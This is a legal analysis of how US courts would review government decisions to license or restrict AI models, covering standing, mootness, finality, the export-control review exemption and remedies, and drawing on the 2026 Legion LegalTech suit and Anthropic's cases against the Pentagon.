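Before considering the arguments against a licensing decision, a judge will ask whether the plaintiff is entitled to sue, whether the agency's decision is final, and whether a ruling would still make a difference. A company facing a fine has an obvious stake in the case, but other people affected by a licensing decision may have even strong challenges dismissed on these grounds.

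### Who has standing

To have standing to sue under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could probably remedy. A developer that is denied a license has standing because the denial keeps its model off the market and a court could reopen the application.

A customer's injury is less direct, since the government acts against the developer, which then cuts off the customer. But in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court held seven to two that fuel producers could challenge federal approval of California rules that pushed carmakers to sell more electric cars. The Court reasoned that lower gasoline sales were a predictable result of the rules. A business that has built its product on a blocked model can make the same argument.

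A rival's lawsuit would normally challenge the approval of a competitor's license, for example because the regulator had excused the competitor from a test. Courts accept extra competition as an injury. But the rival's interest must also be one that the statute arguably protects, and a safety statute may not protect market share. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. Thomas* (1989), the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a challenge from companies that sold advanced waste treatment and wanted stricter rules that would have brought them business. A laboratory that wanted its competitors to meet its own high safety standards could face the same objection.

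Safety groups have the hardest time establishing standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to make an abortion drug easier to get. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because they did not prescribe the drug and the FDA required nothing of them. Their organizations could not establish standing by spending money to oppose the FDA either.

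A group can sometimes sue over a risk to its members. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule was about one in 200,000, so two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer because of it. Nobody can calculate the risk from a new AI model that way. A hospital that hackers had already attacked using an earlier version of the model would be a much better plaintiff than an organization worried about human extinction.

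### Outsiders and *NRC v. Texas*

Even outsiders with a real injury may lose because of how Congress worded the statute. *NRC v. Texas* (2025) concerned a Nuclear Regulatory Commission license for a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state and Fasken Land and Minerals, a company with land and oil interests nearby, objected. A federal appeals court threw out the license.

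The Supreme Court reversed six to three without deciding whether the commission had the power to grant the license. The law on nuclear licenses lets only a "party" to the commission's proceeding seek review in court. Texas had submitted comments, which did not make it a party, and the commission had refused Fasken's request to intervene. Fasken could challenge that refusal in court, and had already done so and lost, but it could not challenge the license itself. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that both had participated enough to count as parties.

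If an AI statute used the same word, the applicant might be the only one able to challenge a decision, particularly if the tests were classified and the proceeding closed. No one could then ask a judge to review a careless or corrupt approval. Congress could avoid this by giving people with a concrete interest a right to intervene, or by letting any "adversely affected" person sue. Competitors could then use lawsuits to delay a launch, but a short filing deadline, with the license remaining in force during the case, would limit the delay.

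### The *Legion* lawsuit

One Anthropic customer, the American litigation software company Legion LegalTech, sued over the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, filing *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington on June 23. Legion claimed in its complaint a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

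The government could argue that its letter restricted only foreign nationals and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone else. That argument would probably not defeat standing, because the letter was predictably going to cause a general shutdown. Unlike the platforms in *Murthy v. Missouri*, Anthropic had no apparent reason of its own to cut off its users.

Mootness is the bigger problem. A court cannot decide a case once a ruling would no longer affect the parties, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the last controls a week after Legion sued. There appears to be no reported ruling in the case, so it is unclear whether the withdrawal made it moot.

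Legion's best precedent is *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued over being on the No Fly List, and the government took him off it while the case was pending. It promised not to put him back based on what it then knew. The Court unanimously held that this did not end the case, because the government had not shown that it would avoid acting the same way again. Lutnick's department has promised even less, and the head of its export bureau warned in July that it could still restrict models.

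Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a judge to resolve. The June controls lasted 18 days, which is short enough. But the exception also requires a reasonable expectation that Legion will be affected again, and a future order might cover another model for a different reason. A judge could reasonably decide this either way. Legion can't use a claim for damages to keep the case going, because the APA doesn't allow damages against the government.

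### When a decision is final

The APA generally allows courts to review only final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A letter refusing a license is final. A poor test result or an auditor's critical report normally is not, unless the statute makes it binding. An official's request to delay a launch, like the one OpenAI received for GPT-5.6, is not final either.

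An agency cannot avoid review by calling its order preliminary. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the EPA ordered an Idaho couple to restore land they had filled in to build a house, and argued that they could not sue until the agency went to court to enforce the order. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the couple could sue without waiting, because they faced growing penalties and the agency had nothing more to decide.

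A developer can sometimes challenge a licensing rule before applying for a license. *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967) let drug companies contest a labeling rule before it was enforced, because the question was purely legal and the companies otherwise had to pay for new labels or risk prosecution. For the same reasons, a claim that a licensing rule exceeds the statute would often be ripe, meaning ready for a court to decide. A developer who thinks a hacking test is inaccurate would usually have to wait for a result before suing.

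If the agency unreasonably delays its decision, the developer can ask a court to order it to decide. Judges give agencies a lot of time, sometimes years, and cannot dictate the outcome. A statutory deadline would make this remedy much more useful.

In the D.C. Circuit, a company's pending request for an agency to reconsider a decision usually makes the decision nonfinal for that company, so a lawsuit filed in the meantime is premature. A company that received a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act could therefore lose time by suing and requesting reconsideration simultaneously. The Act's sponsors should specify that a request for reconsideration does not affect the right to sue.

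### What a judge reviews

Most challenges to a refusal would rely on the APA's ban on "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had canceled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts, because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Court set the cancellation aside, since the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. A decision fails this test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

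Suppose a regulator refuses to license a model that completed 60 percent of the tasks in a hacking test, but approves a competitor's model that completed 65 percent. If the regulator does not explain why it treated them differently, a court would very probably set the refusal aside. If the regulator explains that the first model found a new way into hospital networks, the court would probably accept that explanation even if outside experts disagreed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a nuclear licensing case, the Supreme Court said that a court should be "at its most deferential" when reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science, and AI evaluation fits that description well.

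The judge considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the department's stated reason, enforcing voting-rights law, appeared contrived.

### The export-control exemption

Ordinary APA review does not apply to export controls. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, "functions exercised under" the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from the APA's judicial review provisions and its notice-and-comment rules.

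A developer can still bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told it he was gay. The Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under the APA but could still argue that it violated the Constitution, because Congress must be very clear if it intends to bar courts from hearing such claims. A developer could therefore sue over an export order that punished its speech or denied it due process.

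A company can also argue that an order is *ultra vires*, or beyond the agency's legal power, but it has to show much more than a mistaken reading of the statute. In *NRC v. Texas*, the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass" that rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that export law did not let Commerce blacklist it over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it at an early stage because no clear and mandatory provision prohibited the listing.

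The choice between ordinary and ultra vires review could have decided the *Legion* case. Under ordinary review, the government would need to show that access to a hosted model is an export under the best reading of the law. Under ultra vires review, a merely plausible reading might be enough. Legion's stronger argument would be that Commerce skipped a step the statute requires before it can control an emerging technology, but Legion would also have to defeat the order's second legal ground.

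Challengers might try to read the exemption narrowly. Lawfare suggested such a reading of a different statute, which bars review when the Pentagon limits disclosure of a supply-chain decision. That bar might protect only the choice to keep information secret, in Lawfare's view. The export exemption has no comparable condition. A challenger could still argue that an unlawful order is not a function "under" the Act, but that would leave the exemption with almost no effect.

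The Commerce Department would run several of the proposed AI regimes, so it might be able to choose between a licensing power that judges review normally and an export power that they barely review. Congress should make APA review available for any order that restricts Americans' access to a model, whatever statute the department cites.

### What a court can order

A developer that wins under the APA will seldom get a license from the court, because the court will usually send the decision back to the agency. Temporary relief may matter more than the final judgment when a model may be obsolete within a year.

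Before granting such relief, a judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it faces harm that a later ruling could not repair, and how delay would affect the government and the public. A stay works well against a revocation or shutdown because it lets the model go back online. It does little for a first-time applicant, because suspending a refusal still leaves the company without a license. The company would need an injunction letting it release the model, and few judges would grant one over a security agency's objection.

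*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits who can benefit from an injunction. Three federal judges had blocked President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, and their injunctions applied to everyone in the country. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

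The limit on universal injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* hardly matters to a developer challenging an order addressed only to it. It matters more when a licensing rule binds the whole industry, because an injunction for one developer would leave its competitors bound until they sued too. Developers could instead bring a class action or ask a court to vacate the rule under the APA, which *CASA* did not forbid.

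Export orders fall outside the APA, so that second option is probably unavailable. If Legion had won, the judge might have barred the government only from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion. Even then Anthropic, which is not a party to the suit, could have kept the model offline.

### Two rulings on one company

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of how judges would treat a license refusal based on national security. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in a California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

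Anthropic won in California on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a thin record, with the government's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three challenged actions. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

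Judge Rita Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company making this claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied on Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on the memorandum's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily and had denied Anthropic a prior hearing without showing that the matter was urgent, but she left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

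On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not matter, because the company shapes Claude's behavior in every new version.

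Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could make ordinary license terms count as security risks.

The two statutes define risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the one before her. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from much the same facts. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without reprisal, and inferred that its refusal to sign caused the exclusion. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions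 had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk, and inferred that its public criticism was the cause.

The timing cannot settle this, because Anthropic's February 26 statement was both a refusal and a public criticism. The memorandum's complaints about the press support Lin's view. So does the breadth of the measures before her, which included a ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would replace Claude, but not why it would impose that ban. The exclusion before the D.C. Circuit was narrower and easier to justify as a purchasing decision.

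Both rulings could still be overturned. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with the California decision also give the judges reason to rehear the case.

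### A license refused on security grounds

A regulator that refused a license because a model failed a classified hacking test would have a better case than the Pentagon had in California, because it would be relying on a measured danger in the product instead of distrust of the company. The D.C. Circuit majority called for "more deference" on national security assessments, and even Lin accepted that the government deserves some. A developer's most useful evidence would therefore be a comparison with weaker models, like the one Anthropic made over Fable 5.

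The D.C. Circuit's reasoning on free speech would help a licensing agency less. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous. That reasoning concerns a customer's choice, whereas a licensing agency's refusal stops sales to everyone. Lin drew a similar distinction. She declined to apply the more lenient test for the government's treatment of its own contractors because the Pentagon had used its power to govern, not merely its power to buy.

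Retaliation would still be hard to prove against a careful official. Hegseth and the president attacked Anthropic on social media before the formal findings existed. A regulator that said nothing in public and cited a failed test could argue it would have refused the license anyway. The developer would then need evidence such as internal messages or the approval of a competitor that had the same test score.

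The statute's wording may matter more than deference. The D.C. Circuit majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" broad dictionary meanings. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling. If a licensing law let officials refuse any model posing a "security risk," a court could read that phrase just as broadly. An official might then call a developer's own safety restrictions a risk because they could stop the model from working when the government needed it. Congress can prevent this by defining the risk as a model's ability to cause specified harms.

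An agency's procedural mistakes may not help the developer much either. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon gave it no chance to respond before excluding it. The D.C. Circuit held that any error was harmless, because the company had since presented its arguments to Hegseth and he had rejected them. A developer denied a license without a hearing should therefore state exactly what evidence it would have offered and how that evidence might have changed the result.

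Winning may also take too long. Lin granted a preliminary injunction within 17 days of Anthropic's complaint. But the D.C. Circuit refused a stay in April, giving less weight to one company's financial losses than to the military's control of its AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court expedited the case, but its decision still came 200 days after Anthropic filed. A developer whose model earns most of its revenue in its first year could lose more than half of that year waiting for a ruling.
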